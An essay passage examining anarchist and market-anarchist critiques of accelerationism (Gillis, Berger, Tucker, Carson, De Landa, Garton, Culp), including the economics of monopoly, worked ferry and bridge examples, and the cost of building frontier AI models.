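Gillis accuses the accelerationists of misunderstanding what drives progress, and compares them to a cult survivor who hesitantly suggests that perhaps one shouldn't eat babies. He thinks exchange, science and communication are already liberating, whereas accelerationists write as if people had to go through something dreadful to benefit from them. His main evidence is the anthology's call to accelerate capitalism's "uprooting, alienating, decoding, abstractive tendencies". He asks why, if science and reason are good, accelerationists recommend them in words like these.

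Gillis thinks this wording leads to the old strategy of making things worse until they break. His counterexample is the Congo under Belgian rule, where the colonisers mutilated villagers and killed millions of people, and no liberating collapse followed. This criticism of the strategy is hard to answer, but it is unfair to the manifesto. Williams and Srnicek complain that capitalism has failed to reduce work or stress, and they never ask for more misery. Gillis himself approves of their focus on technology, and he takes the worst phrases from the anthology and the history of the word.

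This dispute rests on a disagreement about what capitalism is. Gillis uses the word for the accumulation of capital and the normality of wage labour, and he regards markets as a separate force that often works against both. He thinks Marxists treat society as "a single beast" when it is really "a messy battlefield". He admits that the state and capital use market forces as fuel in some places, but says they are "at war" with those forces in others, as when politicians and police chiefs call for bans on cryptography, which lets people communicate and trade without supervision.

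Gillis claims that accumulation is "in no way inherently emergent" from exchange, but a simple invented example suggests that some of it is. A thousand traders start with £100 each in a market with no patents, landlords or government contracts. Every year, each trader gains or loses 20 per cent of what they have, with equal chances. The average stays at about £100, but a gain followed by a loss turns £100 into £96. After ten years, a trader with five good years and five bad ones has £82, while the rare trader with ten good years has £619. After fifty years, the typical trader has about £36, and luck alone has made a few people rich enough to employ the rest. Gillis could say that competition would reduce the largest gains and that today's fortunes owe much more to law than to luck. He may well be right, but that would still make the separation between markets and accumulation a matter of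 degree.

Gillis also puts his argument in the vocabulary of Deleuze and Guattari, with the market as the force that uproots people and capital as the force that fixes them in place. He concedes that they treated market and capital as parts of "an integral whole", and says that this is "both true and not true". His division misreads *Anti-Oedipus*, in which capital also uproots people a great deal. An employer who draws a worker from the countryside to the city is accumulating capital, and the mortgage that later ties her to one house is a market transaction. But Gillis is making a claim about economies, so he needs evidence from economies, and his argument doesn't depend on Deleuze and Guattari agreeing with him.

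In 2015 Gillis thought the evidence favoured him. He wrote that capitalism was "decidedly not succeeding at reterritorializing", because hackers were building faster than the American security services could keep up, and culture was becoming too complicated for anyone to control. His optimism on this point has held up badly. Williams was already describing the opposite in his conversation with Salemy, where he said social media companies had taken something like the old message boards and turned it into something users did not control. Ten years later Noys wrote that corporations dominated online spaces and that the platforms where accelerationists had once argued were decaying.

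### Coordination without command

Gillis's other main accusation is that Williams and Srnicek use their rejection of localism to reject bottom-up organisation as well. Localism is an attachment to what is small and near, while bottom-up organisation concerns who makes the decisions. Programmers on several continents can write free software together with nobody in command, so organisation can be bottom-up without being local. Rejecting localism therefore doesn't require accepting hierarchy. This seems to me the best argument in the review, and the manifesto has no reply to it because it treats "localism, direct action, and relentless horizontalism" as one thing.

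Gillis is less careful about how much hierarchy Williams and Srnicek want. He quotes their line that "sectarianism is the death knell of the left" and replies that in that case he would like as much sectarianism as possible, but he leaves out the rest of the clause, "as much as centralization is". He also does not address their call for an "ecology of organisations" with different tactics. He compares planning to carving a figure from a block of granite, with the result fixed in advance. But Williams and Srnicek say that nobody can predict precisely what an action will lead to, and that a plan has to work with whatever circumstances arise.

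They answered the charge of technocracy in *Speed Trials*, though without naming Gillis. Srnicek distinguishes the authority of experts from that of rulers, since people defer to a doctor's knowledge without letting doctors govern them. He accepts that experts became a ruling class in the Soviet Union and China, and says that "a variety of mechanisms" must prevent this. He doesn't name any, though an anarchist would need to know what they are to judge his answer. Srnicek also suggests that the left could design platforms, meaning shared infrastructure that encourages some kinds of behaviour without determining what people build on it. This idea is closer to Gillis's position than either side seems to have noticed.

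Large technical systems need different amounts of central control. On the internet, thousands of separately owned networks pass data under agreements with their neighbours, and no central office chooses the route. They still depend on common technical rules and a shared system for allocating addresses. An electricity grid needs tighter control because supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so somebody must be able to tell a power station to change its output. Anarchists can accept common rules, and even a control room, if people have agreed to them and are free to leave. Williams and Srnicek never say what their vertical authority could do to someone who refused the plan.

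Climate change, the first problem in the manifesto, is harder for Gillis. In a later handbook chapter, *Anarchy and Transhumanism* (2020), he writes that methods for removing carbon from the air already exist but politics is holding them back, since states subsidise wasteful infrastructure for the benefit of large firms. Ending those subsidies might well cut emissions, but removing carbon benefits even people who pay nothing, so a trader has little reason to pay for it. Some voluntary arrangement might cover the cost, but it would have to work worldwide.

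### Anarcho-transhumanism

In place of accelerationism, Gillis openly embraces science and technology, which he argues give people more choices. This position is called anarcho-transhumanism, and his chapter reduces it to the principle that people should expand their physical freedom just as they expand their social freedom. Transhumanists want people to be able to change their own bodies and surroundings. The anarchists among them took up the name in the early 2000s, largely in response to primitivism, the view that technology and civilisation are themselves sources of domination. Many had previously held that view. Their projects include running abortion clinics, giving out naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and printing artificial limbs for children.

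Anarcho-transhumanists have much in common with left-accelerationists. Gillis quotes the manifesto's claim that capitalism suppresses technology as much as it unleashes it, and says that anarcho-transhumanists had been arguing this for years. Both groups oppose intellectual property and want machines to free people from drudgery. By 2020 he described the two traditions as in "close dialogue", though he still thought an anarchist could not accept the accelerationists' "verticalism". They also differ over basic income, which he regards as useful relief but a clumsy substitute for breaking up concentrations of capital.

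Gillis attributes the suppression of technology to violence rather than to the pursuit of profit. When a state or an army makes a resource artificially cheap, it also makes research that uses that resource more profitable. He says that the French inventor Augustin Mouchot built a cost-effective solar steam engine in the nineteenth century, and that it would have gone into mass production if Britain had not forced conquered people in India to mine coal. He gives no source for this, and one engine is weak evidence for a broad claim. But the general mechanism is plausible, and it explains how a market anarchist can blame the state for the failure to develop some technologies.

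He also expects technology to favour the weak, because each new tool opens new ways to attack, and an attacker needs only one while a defender has to guard against them all. States and large companies have the most to defend, so in the end "everyone gets a veto" and people have to settle their disputes by consensus. But a hospital or a city's water supply also has to guard against every attack, and consensus is little protection against one person with a powerful weapon who doesn't want to settle anything.

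Gillis disagrees with most other enthusiasts for technology about AI. He called the transhumanist focus on building a superior machine mind "silly" while poverty wastes billions of human minds, and argued that freeing the potential Einsteins in slums and mines would bring about an explosion of intelligence sooner. This forecast has aged badly, since AI has advanced much faster since 2020 than the liberation of the poor. His moral objection does not depend on it. He thinks that if people create such minds, they will owe them "compassion and liberty", and he finds it terrifying that the usual question is how to control them.

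## Edmund Berger's market-anarchist reading of Deleuze and Guattari

Unlike Gillis, Edmund Berger uses Deleuze and Guattari to support his position. In his January 2017 essay for C4SS, he argues that they put the state, rather than trade, at the centre of capitalism. If they are right, a market with no state would not be capitalist, and their advice to go further "in the movement of the market" would lead out of capitalism.

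### How the argument runs

Deleuze and Guattari found two movements in capitalism, uprooting and fixing in place. Berger starts from these and calls the second a set of "stabilization mechanisms". For instance, an employer needs staff who keep coming to work, and a landlord needs tenants who can't stay without paying.

Berger quotes a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* in which "government bureaucracies and the forces of law and order" work harder to fix things in place as capitalism uproots more of them, and absorb a growing share of the surplus. Another line places the state, its police and its army "at the heart of production itself". Berger concludes that the state is part of capitalism's machinery and not a neutral party outside it. In his 2016 draft of the argument he had called the system "wholly contingent on the state's intervention".

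In the same passage, Deleuze and Guattari list "States, nations, families" as what capitalism keeps bringing back, but Berger uses only the first. Families and employers also fix people in place, and neither would disappear if the police did. Berger's argument depends on the state doing almost all of the fixing, but the passage shows only that it does a lot.

Berger applies the axiomatic, capitalism's set of adjustable rules, to political opponents as well as to money. A protest movement can win a law and a government department and end up helping to run what it opposed, so he regards social democracy as a stronger form of capitalism rather than a way out. He regards privatisation and deregulation as one more round of adding and removing rules. A government that sells a railway, for example, also chooses the buyer, writes the contract and enforces it. This view lets him favour markets and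 still oppose neoliberalism. But he goes too far when he asks how different the "basic mechanics" of a social-democratic state are from those of a fascist one, leaving aside nationalism and style, because elections and independent courts are also part of a state's mechanics.

The last concept is the "apparatus of capture", Deleuze and Guattari's term in *A Thousand Plateaus* for the means by which a state seizes activity that began outside it. It works through rent, profit and taxation. They were rewriting what Marx called the trinity formula, the doctrine that land naturally yields rent, capital yields profit and labour yields wages. Their version replaces wages with tax and attributes all three to the state.

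Berger argues that rent and profit depend on the state, as taxes do, though less obviously. He says rent depends on property titles that the police will enforce, and he quotes the novelist Robert Anton Wilson, who said he wouldn't pay it for a day after the police stopped collecting it. He also says that the easier a market is to enter, the harder it is to keep profits high for long, so established firms need monopolies from the state. This claim about profit comes from economics, not from Deleuze and Guattari, and his conclusion depends on it. If large profits can survive free entry, a stateless market may still have capitalists.

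### Greek coins, surplus goods and war machines

Berger traces this view of the state to writers Deleuze and Guattari had read. One was the philosopher Michel Foucault, who lectured in 1970–71 on money in ancient Greece. Foucault distinguished money that the state imposed from currency that arose among traders, and he thought the imposed kind existed for taxation from the beginning. A farmer who owes tax in the city's coin has to sell something to get coins, even if he doesn't want to trade, and if he can't, he goes into debt. Deleuze and Guattari concluded from this that heavy taxes are "good for business".

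But Foucault also said that Greek money prevented both excessive wealth and extreme poverty. The state he describes keeps everyone in their rank, including the rich. The lectures are better evidence that money was a tool of government than that governments create fortunes.

Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, two American Marxists, supplied a modern version in *Monopoly Capital* (1966). They argued that the economy tended to stagnate because a few giant firms dominated it and could produce more than they could sell. Governments made up the difference by spending on welfare, roads and weapons. If steelmakers can produce 100 million tonnes a year and have customers for 80 million, a military order for 15 million brings them close to full capacity. Baran and Sweezy concluded that such spending increased private profits, even after taxes.

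This supports Berger's claim that big business depends on the state, but the order of events is awkward for him. In Baran and Sweezy's account, the giant firms had already grown large for other reasons before the government stepped in to sustain them.

The third source is the anthropologist Pierre Clastres's account of societies that fend off the state, which Land extended to cover capitalism. Deleuze and Guattari built on this account with the "war machine", their term for a group or practice that operates outside the state's control and fights it. Despite the name, few of Berger's examples are armies. He lists activist groups, street gangs, pirates, some commercial organisations and agorists, who trade outside the law in the hope of depriving the state of revenue. He warns that war machines can escape the state and still be violent, tribal or even fascist.

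### Metalworkers and hackers

Berger's main examples of capture are artisans, stonemasons, merchants and metalworkers. Marxists tend to dismiss them as petty-bourgeois, meaning small proprietors with no revolutionary role. Deleuze and Guattari found these groups interesting because they did not depend entirely on the local state's stores. A smith with a rare skill could take it elsewhere. Ancient states responded by putting metalworkers under strict bureaucratic control and monopolising foreign trade for the benefit of the ruling class, so peasants gained little from the new metals.

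He thinks hackers have repeated this history. In his account, tinkerers made the decisive inventions in computing and communications, the state's intellectual property laws gave large corporations control of them, and those laws now obstruct further invention. Berger gives no names, but Apple fits well. In 1976 Steve Wozniak handed out the circuit diagrams of his first computer at a California hobbyists' club. Seven years later an appeals court ruled that copyright covered the operating system of Apple, which he had co-founded, in a case against a rival that had copied it.

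The pattern is also older than software. Manuel De Landa (1996), a philosopher who works on Deleuze and economic history, quotes the historian Fernand Braudel's finding that the new ideas in the first cotton revolution came from small businesses. Braudel added that such discoveries "sooner or later fall into the hands of the holders of capital". He does not mention patents there, and holders of capital can take over an invention without them. A company can make a great deal of money from free software, which anyone may copy, by running it on more computers than its rivals can afford.

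### What would be accelerating

Berger wants exchange and invention to accelerate outside the state's rules. He writes that a "left-wing anarchist accelerationism" would have to place its political horizon "beyond axiomatics", so winning better rules would not achieve its aim. Change would come from what Deleuze and Guattari call the "molecular" level, meaning people's particular desires and dealings with each other, rather than from a collective that claims to speak for everyone. This rules out both Srnicek and Williams's planners and Land's company-states.

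Berger says almost nothing about what anyone should do. The closest he comes to a tactic is quoting a 1992 remark by Deleuze that named piracy and computer viruses as forms of resistance. His essay does little to answer an objection made the summer before in C4SS's *Postmodern Philosophy and Market Anarchism* (2016), that Deleuze's ideas lead to "lifestyle anarchism", in which people live differently but leave institutions largely as they were.

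Berger calls the essay a "cursory exploration". He says it would be "utterly incorrect" to reduce all of Deleuze and Guattari's politics to "free-market communism", but equally incorrect to pretend that markets don't matter to them. By contrast, Culp's *A Method to the Madness* (2019) presents their method as revolutionary Marxism turned on its head. Berger prefers to call it "a very funny kind of Marxism", and he cites Lyotard's observation that *Anti-Oedipus* is silent about class struggle.

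The term "free-market communism" comes from Holland's *Nomad Citizenship* (2011), which also starts from Deleuze and Guattari. Holland would abolish the labour market and keep most others. Cooperatives that own themselves would trade with each other, and people would gradually leave capitalism as these alternatives grew, in what he calls a "slow-motion general strike". Berger differs from him partly in emphasis. Holland offers a system, whereas Berger treats markets as one part of a politics of escape and says little about wages.

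They disagree more seriously about power. Holland thinks political control of markets mattered historically, but that the economic power of concentrated capital now does most of the damage, because large firms can set prices by themselves. C4SS's *Eugene Holland. Nomad Citizenship*, a friendly review, disputes this, saying the price-setting power would "evaporate in fairly short order" without subsidies, intellectual property and the enforcement of land titles. Milburn, in *Nomad Citizenship, Free-Market Communism and the Slow-Motion General Strike*, a review from the socialist left, has the opposite worry and asks what would stop money from turning into capital again. Berger's accelerationism must also answer that question, and he draws his answer from the economics of Benjamin Tucker and Kevin Carson.

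### Four monopolies and a ferry

In his 1888 essay *State Socialism and Anarchism*, Tucker blamed interest, rent and profit on four monopolies that governments create. These include tariffs, patents and the land monopoly, which protects titles to land that the owner neither occupies nor cultivates.

Tucker thought the money monopoly was the worst of the monopolies. American law taxed private banknotes at 10 per cent, so only privileged banks could issue money. With free banking, he expected competition to cut interest to the cost of running a bank, which he put at under 0.75 per cent. Anyone could then borrow to start a business, employers would have to compete for workers, and wages would rise until they equalled what labour produced. Nobody would pay high rent either, since building a house with a cheap loan would cost less.

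His interest rate is too low, because lenders also have to cover bad debts. If a bank lends £100 each to 100 people and three never repay, it loses £300, but interest at three-quarters of one per cent on the £10,000 brings in only £75. Free banking could still lower interest rates, but not to almost zero.

Tucker's general point about privilege is easier to defend, and an invented example shows how it works. A harbour town issues only two ferry licences. Each boat can carry 20,000 passengers a year and costs £100,000 a year to run, including wages for the owner and crew and savings towards a new boat, so a full boat costs £5 per passenger. At a fare of £9, 40,000 people a year want to cross, which fills both boats, and each £1 cut in the fare would bring another 10,000. The town then abolishes the licences, so anyone with a boat may run a ferry.

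| Boats | Fare that fills them | Passengers a year | Profit per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £9 | 40,000 | £80,000 |
| 3 | £7 | 60,000 | £40,000 |
| 4 | £5 | 80,000 | £0 |

Nobody adds a fifth boat, because it would lose money. The owners still earn their wages, but each has lost the £80,000 that came from holding a licence rather than from sailing well. While the licences lasted, an investor who wanted a 10 per cent return would have paid £800,000 for one, and would then have needed the £9 fare to get the money back.

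The four owners might agree to charge £7. *Corporations versus the Market; or, Whip Conflation Now* (Cato Unbound, 2008), by the left-libertarian philosopher Roderick Long, explains why such agreements tend to break down. Each owner gains by secretly undercutting the others, and a high fare attracts new boats. Firms therefore want the state to enforce the agreement, sometimes indirectly. For example, if the town required every ferry to have leather seats, an owner with a cheaper boat couldn't compete on price.

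Carson has spent two decades applying this reasoning to whole economies. In C4SS's *Free Markets & Capitalism?* (2015), a written debate with two critics, he predicts that in a free market most profit would be "self-liquidating", since competitors would soon copy whatever earned it. He expects profits to last only where something restricts entry, such as a licence, a zoning law against home businesses or a patent. In his account, American electrical firms used patents to form cartels. General Electric and Westinghouse exchanged patents, and RCA began as a pool of five radio manufacturers' patents.

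Carson also argues that the state created the original division between owners and workers. English landlords enclosed common land with Parliament's help, which left many peasants dependent on wages. Laws stopped the poor from leaving their parishes to look for better work, and the authorities then auctioned them off to factory owners who were short of labour. This history makes it hard to describe early industrial capitalism as the result of free exchange, but it doesn't show that free exchange would have produced equality, because that has never been tested.

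Tucker lost confidence that ending privilege would be enough. In a postscript of 1926, he wrote that free competition would have crippled the Standard Oil group when it controlled $50 million, but it now controlled perhaps $10 billion. A company that rich could set aside money every year to sell at a loss until every competitor had gone. He concluded that somebody would have to confiscate the great fortunes by force, "through the State or in defiance of it", before his economics could work. The postscript, which Berger does not mention, implies that a fortune can remain after the privilege that created it ends. Removing the state might therefore leave today's owners in charge.

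### Markets and antimarkets

De Landa's *Markets and Antimarkets in the World Economy* gives a historical version of the distinction, based on who sets prices. Sellers in a small town's market take whatever price supply and demand produce, while a monopoly sets its own. Braudel, whose research De Landa follows, found that capitalism had been on the price-setting side since it began in thirteenth-century Italy. He called capitalism the "antimarket", the word Fisher later used against Land. If Braudel is right, capitalism did not start out competitive and become monopolistic later.

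Venice is De Landa's best example of an alliance between capital and the state. Its merchants seemed to compete freely, but the city as a whole controlled access to the spice markets of the eastern Mediterranean. The state arsenal built ships that carried the trade and fought to protect it.

De Landa's history is also a problem for Berger. China and the Islamic world had large-scale trade too, but no antimarkets. De Landa reports that historians attribute this to repressive states, which prevented anyone from accumulating capital on a large scale. Since some states protected big capital and others suppressed it, abolishing the state would remove both influences, and the theory gives no way to tell which would matter more. De Landa adds that any market above a certain size "spontaneously generates a hierarchy", with luxury goods at the top and food at the bottom. Decades before Berger wrote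 about hackers, De Landa had warned readers not to assume that decentralised networks are revolutionary.

### Do large profits need the state?

Economies of scale are the simplest reason to doubt that they do. Suppose somebody in the harbour town builds a toll bridge that costs £250,000 a year in repayments and upkeep, however many people use it. She charges just under £5, takes almost all 80,000 passengers from the ferries, and collects about £400,000 a year, which leaves a profit of £150,000. A second bridge would at best get half the traffic, or £200,000, and lose money. Nobody builds one, so her profit lasts even though anyone is free to build a bridge without a licence.

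The market anarchist's best reply is that the bridge needn't have a single owner. The passengers could form a cooperative, build the bridge themselves and cover its costs with a fare of about £2.35. Carson thinks much of a free economy would work this way, through commons and mutual societies, and says that by "free market" he means only that trade for money is allowed. This is a good answer for a bridge whose users live nearby and know each other, but a market anarchist who gives it can no longer claim that competition alone removes the profit.

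Derek Wall, a Green Party politician and ecosocialist, argued in the C4SS debate that larger firms drive out smaller ones because they buy in bulk, invest earlier in machines and survive recessions better. He also named Facebook, Uber, Twitter and Amazon, whose services become more useful as more people join them (network effects). A better-designed rival to Facebook is of little use to someone whose friends are all on Facebook.

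Carson answered that economies of scale are mostly outdated or the result of subsidies. A big factory must keep selling to pay its high fixed costs, which makes it fragile, so its owners turn to the state for stability. A workshop with few costs can wait out a bad year. Some of Carson's own evidence weakens his argument. He recalls that America's three big car makers agreed in the early 1960s not to introduce new features until all of them were ready, apparently without any help from the government. His reply to Wall also leaves out the platforms, although a market anarchist could point to email, where the network is built on a shared standard rather than owned by one company.

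Transport is the subsidy Carson relies on most. In *The Distorting Effects of Transportation Subsidies*, he explains that cheap long-distance shipping helps national firms beat local ones. The direction of this effect is hard to dispute, but its size is less clear. Fegley (2016), in *Kevin Carson and the Freed Market*, points out that Carson gives no figures comparing the costs of small and large producers with and without subsidised railways. Fegley cites an estimate that fewer than 19,000 of America's 260,000 miles of railway received subsidies, and says mass production grew fastest in regions with few subsidised lines. James J. Hill built his Great Northern railway without a subsidy and was known for cutting rates. This evidence badly weakens Carson's argument from railways but does not affect his argument from patents.

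Steven Horwitz, a libertarian economist and the other critic in the debate, found it a "very convenient coincidence" that the left-libertarians' free market looks just like the society the left wants anyway. The blog Rad Geek People's Daily states the market anarchists' position more modestly, arguing that economies of scale are real but that beyond some size the costs of bureaucracy outweigh the savings. That size will differ by industry. De Landa describes small textile firms between Bologna and Venice that compete with large corporations and use computer networks to share out orders, so that none is overloaded while another is idle, but nobody has found a similar arrangement for building bridges.

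### The price of a leading AI model

AI is more like the bridge than the textile firms. A company pays for most of a model before anyone uses it, and the high cost doesn't come from a licence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments and other research. A company with 100 million customers would have to recover $50 from each to cover $5 billion. A rival that spent the same amount but had one million customers would have to recover $5,000 from each.

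The cost is also rising. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. The cost has about doubled each year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch found in an older study of 45 leading models. Companies' total bills are growing faster. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year, according to Epoch's *The finances of AI*.

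Chips and electricity would still be expensive in a stateless society, although a market anarchist can argue that patents raise the price of chips. The more a model costs to build before it has any customers, the fewer firms can afford to build one.

Other figures support Carson and look very much like signs of self-liquidating profit. Most of the money pays for finding out what works, so, as Epoch AI notes, a competitor who learns this from the leaders could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI also counts models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and the trend pointed to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Prices are under pressure too. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models offer 90 per cent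 of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost.

This falls somewhat short of the free entry that Berger's argument requires. A fixed threshold gets easier to reach every year while the leading companies keep improving, and 30 models could come from half a dozen companies. A cheap model from one of the leaders does not add a competitor. So the profit on any one model may vanish quickly while the same few firms remain the only ones that can afford to build the next.

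Copying also creates a problem for accelerationists in particular. If a leader spends $5 billion and a follower can match the result for $1 billion, the follower can charge much less, and the leader may never recover its money. The leader could then keep its methods secret or stop exploring. Someone who only wants to end monopoly can accept slower progress in return, but Berger wants invention to speed up once the monopolies are gone. That speed-up is plausible for software that people write at home, but much less so for research that costs billions before it produces anything to copy.

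A cooperative, which worked for the bridge, is also possible here. Five million people paying $100 each could cover OpenAI's final training runs of 2024. Covering all the research behind those runs would take $1,000 each, and the members would have to raise more money the following year if costs kept rising.

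## Unconditional accelerationism and its anarchist readers

Berger's January 2017 essay argued for an anarchist accelerationism but hardly said what an anarchist accelerationist should do. Two months later he gave an answer that many on the left saw as a refusal. He and Vincent Garton were developing unconditional accelerationism (u/acc), the view that no political programme, left or right, steers acceleration, and they wanted politics to stop claiming to direct it.

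The blogger Xenogothic explained the name in a reading list. Other varieties place conditions on accelerationism by tying it to a particular group or goal, whereas u/acc tries to describe the process underneath all of them. Neon Vagabond, an anarchist's website, keeps a copy of the list. Garton went further and thought accelerationism was barely a doctrine. He saw it as a feeling that modern life produces, and one that appeared in writers around the world who had never read each other. Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of "Unconditional Acceleration"* (2018) applies this to the famous line about accelerating the process, arguing that readers have credited the "we" who would do the accelerating with far too much power.

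### Antipraxis

Praxis is the Marxist term for action guided by theory. Garton proposed the opposite in his June 2017 essay *Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis*, which Neon Vagabond quotes at length. Garton calls Srnicek and Williams "managerialists" because they expect things to improve once the left has won enough political power, and he finds this view of human beings intolerable. He dismisses Lenin's question, "What is to be done?", because he thinks the accumulation of capital and the growing complexity of society are too vast for anyone to manage.

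"Do nothing" would still be an answer to Lenin's question, but Garton thinks it is the dullest one. He prefers "Do what thou wilt", the motto of the occultist Aleister Crowley, and adds "Let go." An unconditional accelerationist can pursue whatever she finds good, right or interesting, as long as she realises that "the primary ends that are served are not her own". For example, someone might write an encryption program to protect journalists and find that banks, smugglers and police forces use it too.

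But the journalists would still be safer. People can't choose all the consequences of what they do, but it doesn't follow that their choices are unimportant. It is also unclear whose ends Garton has in mind, since he denies that history is heading for any promised land.

Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) gives a milder version and acknowledges some differences with Garton. It defines praxis as practice that an institution has approved, such as a party's line, and antipraxis as practice outside institutions. It uses marriage as an example. Sexual relationships have changed enormously in a century, but Xenogothic finds no programme behind the change that the left could copy, only people following their instincts and the institution adapting to them.

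Many people simply started to live differently, but Parliament also decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, after years of organised lobbying. Xenogothic doesn't rule out party politics, and mainly wants people to think on a larger scale. This makes antipraxis easier to accept, but also hard to distinguish from ordinary patience.

### Berger's argument from complexity

Garton argues mostly from the scale of what people face. In *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), an essay for the blog Synthetic Zero, Berger tries to show why control fails. He starts from the same feedback loop as Land but writes it in Marx's shorthand, M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities that sell for more money. As the loop spreads through society, governments and firms have to cope with more and more kinds of event at once.

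Yaneer Bar-Yam, who runs the New England Complex Systems Institute, argues that as societies become more complex, networks replace top-down command and each manager can supervise fewer people. A planner also has to be able to observe and classify whatever the plan covers, a requirement that Berger, following the political scientist James Scott, calls legibility. As the world becomes more varied, a planner can observe and classify less of it.

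Berger's evidence includes the work of Ross Ashby, a British cybernetician who built machines called homeostats. Each one kept changing its settings until it reached a balance with the others. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have 25⁴ combinations, or about 390,000, and could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred of them, all connected to each other, have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 140 digits, and would need far longer than the age of the universe to settle.

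Berger concludes that a collective plan could work only by reducing variety. Planners would have to restrict the movement of goods, money and migrants, and stop people from inventing and tinkering. He thinks flexible or decentralised planning has the same problem, and that right-accelerationists tend to be more open about it than left-accelerationists.

The homeostat figure is weaker evidence than he needs. It holds only if every unit affects every other and they all search blindly. If the hundred units form 25 separate groups of four, each group again has only 390,000 combinations and settles within seconds. Ashby himself argued that a brain can adapt only because its parts are partly independent. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors. Anarchists ought to like this answer, since federations of small groups are an old anarchist idea, but it counts against Berger as well as against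 central planners. Complexity makes it very hard to control everything at once from one place, but many other kinds of control remain possible.

The novelist R. Scott Bakker made a different objection in the comments under the essay. Human brains are very complex, he argued, yet people deal with each other well enough using simple rules of thumb. Those rules work while the surroundings stay much the same but fail when they change in new ways. Berger replied that he couldn't see where they disagreed. But if Bakker is right, the obstacle to control is novelty, and slower change would make control easier. Bakker didn't draw that conclusion. He expected attempts to purge novelty to end in brutality, and thought that using new technology to cope with new technology only made the problem worse.

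Berger also borrows Carson's argument that large corporations suffer from the same lack of knowledge as state planners. He predicts that size will become a liability, so decisions will pass to smaller firms and finally to individuals. AI has so far gone the other way, and only a few companies can afford to develop the next leading model.

### What it offers anarchists

Berger told one commenter that he was an anarchist, but that he couldn't speak for everyone else involved in u/acc. The theory probably appealed to him because if no group can direct the process, there is no role for a vanguard party or a planning ministry. He had also been an environmental activist, and evidently his experience of long planning meetings made him welcome a theory that didn't need them. He prefers the term "anti-collective" to "anti-praxis" and names agorism and exit as practices that fit, with political uses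 of cryptography coming later. In Land's version of exit, residents would leave one company-state for another, but Berger wants exit to help dissolve states and monopolies altogether.

He also had some sympathy for "livable enclaves", places where people experiment with other ways of living. But he warned that plans for a new society always lapse into something unplanned, citing examples from New Harmony, Robert Owen's short-lived community in Indiana, to Catalonia and the Soviet Union. Catalonia is a bad example to give anarchists. Workers there took over factories and farms in 1936, but the Republican government and its Communist allies curbed the collectives, and Franco's army destroyed what was left. Enclaves need some way to defend themselves, which seems hard to do without collective action.

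Another commenter, whom Berger addresses as Michael, warned that if nobody steers openly, some group will try to do so "without our knowledge". Anarchists and feminists have met this problem on a smaller scale. In the early 1970s the American feminist Jo Freeman argued that groups with no formal structure end up with informal leaders, whom nobody chose and nobody can remove. Berger replied to Michael by repeating that mass politics would have to suppress variety. That may be true, but a hidden group could still try to steer.

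### Culp's partisans

Culp also rejects planning, but he is a communist who still wants to fight capitalism. His essay sorts accelerationists by how they picture the dialectic, the idea that opposed forces within something drive its development. In one of Marx's examples, a firm earns extra profit by installing machines, but once every firm has them, the general rate of profit tends to fall.

| Picture of the dialectic | What its followers believe | Culp's objection |
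|---|---|---|
| A boomerang | Things rebound once they have hit bottom | Capitalism absorbs the rebound |
| The chase for a high | Speed is worth having for itself | The highs lead to lower lows |
| Careful selection | People can keep capitalism's good side and drop the bad | Experts end up in charge, and communism disappears |

Culp thinks hardly anyone believes in the boomerang except provocateurs such as the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. He links the chase for a high with the Italian Futurists, the Nazis and Land. Careful selection, the category that matters most for market anarchists, covers people who hope for a technological fix. Culp takes his objection to it from Marx's attack on Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, the first person to call himself an anarchist, for wanting "markets without imperialism, profits without exploitation". He extends the objection to De Landa and to admirers of cooperatives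 who rely on Baran and Sweezy, two of the sources behind the market-anarchist case. Market anarchists would reply that exploitation comes from state privilege, not markets, so they aren't just picking out capitalism's nicer features.

Culp criticizes the left-accelerationists just as harshly. He says their manifesto hardly mentions exploitation and never mentions imperialism, and he wonders what they would dislike about capitalism if it stopped holding technology back. They admire Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Culp points out that Zeus took revenge by sending Pandora and her jar of evils, and he reads the myth as a warning that every technical advance also brings harm.

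His alternative is to accelerate "breaking through politics itself". He sees politics as the offering of solutions, which help the state manage people. His "partisan war machine", a term he adapts from Deleuze and Guattari, produces problems that no government can solve and refuses any part in governing. He also contrasts tools, which draw forces towards a centre and put them to work, with weapons, which send them outward. The essay is abstract, but a rent dispute might illustrate the difference. A housing ministry can administer a rent cap that tenants negotiate, but it has nothing to offer tenants who stop paying and make no demands.

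Culp's model of a society that has broken through is Anarres, the barren moon in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed* (1974), where anarchists live without capitalism, a state or very advanced technology. It is an odd choice for a politics that refuses solutions, because they still have to solve practical problems. An office uses computers to match people with jobs, and during a drought the anarchists have to decide who will eat. The hero also discovers that Anarres's committees have become something like a government.

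### From "post-civ" to accelerationism

Neon Vagabond is one person's website, and its writer describes the texts on it as partial and subject to change. They are useful as a first-hand account of how one anarchist became an accelerationist, but they aren't evidence of how many others have.

According to Neon Vagabond's *Accelerationism Triptych 01*, the writer was drifting before 2024 towards "post-civ" anarchism, which looks beyond industrial civilisation and would live on what it leaves behind. She imagined a restful future in which people produced little, invented less and reused the surplus. This was close to degrowth, the proposal to shrink production deliberately to protect the environment. When generative AI arrived, it fascinated her, though she thought companies had made and used it in morally flawed ways, and she was dismayed by how others on the left reacted. She decided that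 degrowth rested on a rejection of desire and change. She later found left and unconditional accelerationist texts, which she said "gave me the words for what I was feeling".

The essay illustrates the choice with the three endings of the video game *Deus Ex*. The player can merge with an AI that rules the world, destroy all communications and start a new dark age, or join the secret elite that already runs everything. The writer knows that these aren't the only futures and treats the choice as a test of temperament. Even so, an anarchist should find it awkward that the ending that brings something new, merging with the AI, is a dictatorship.

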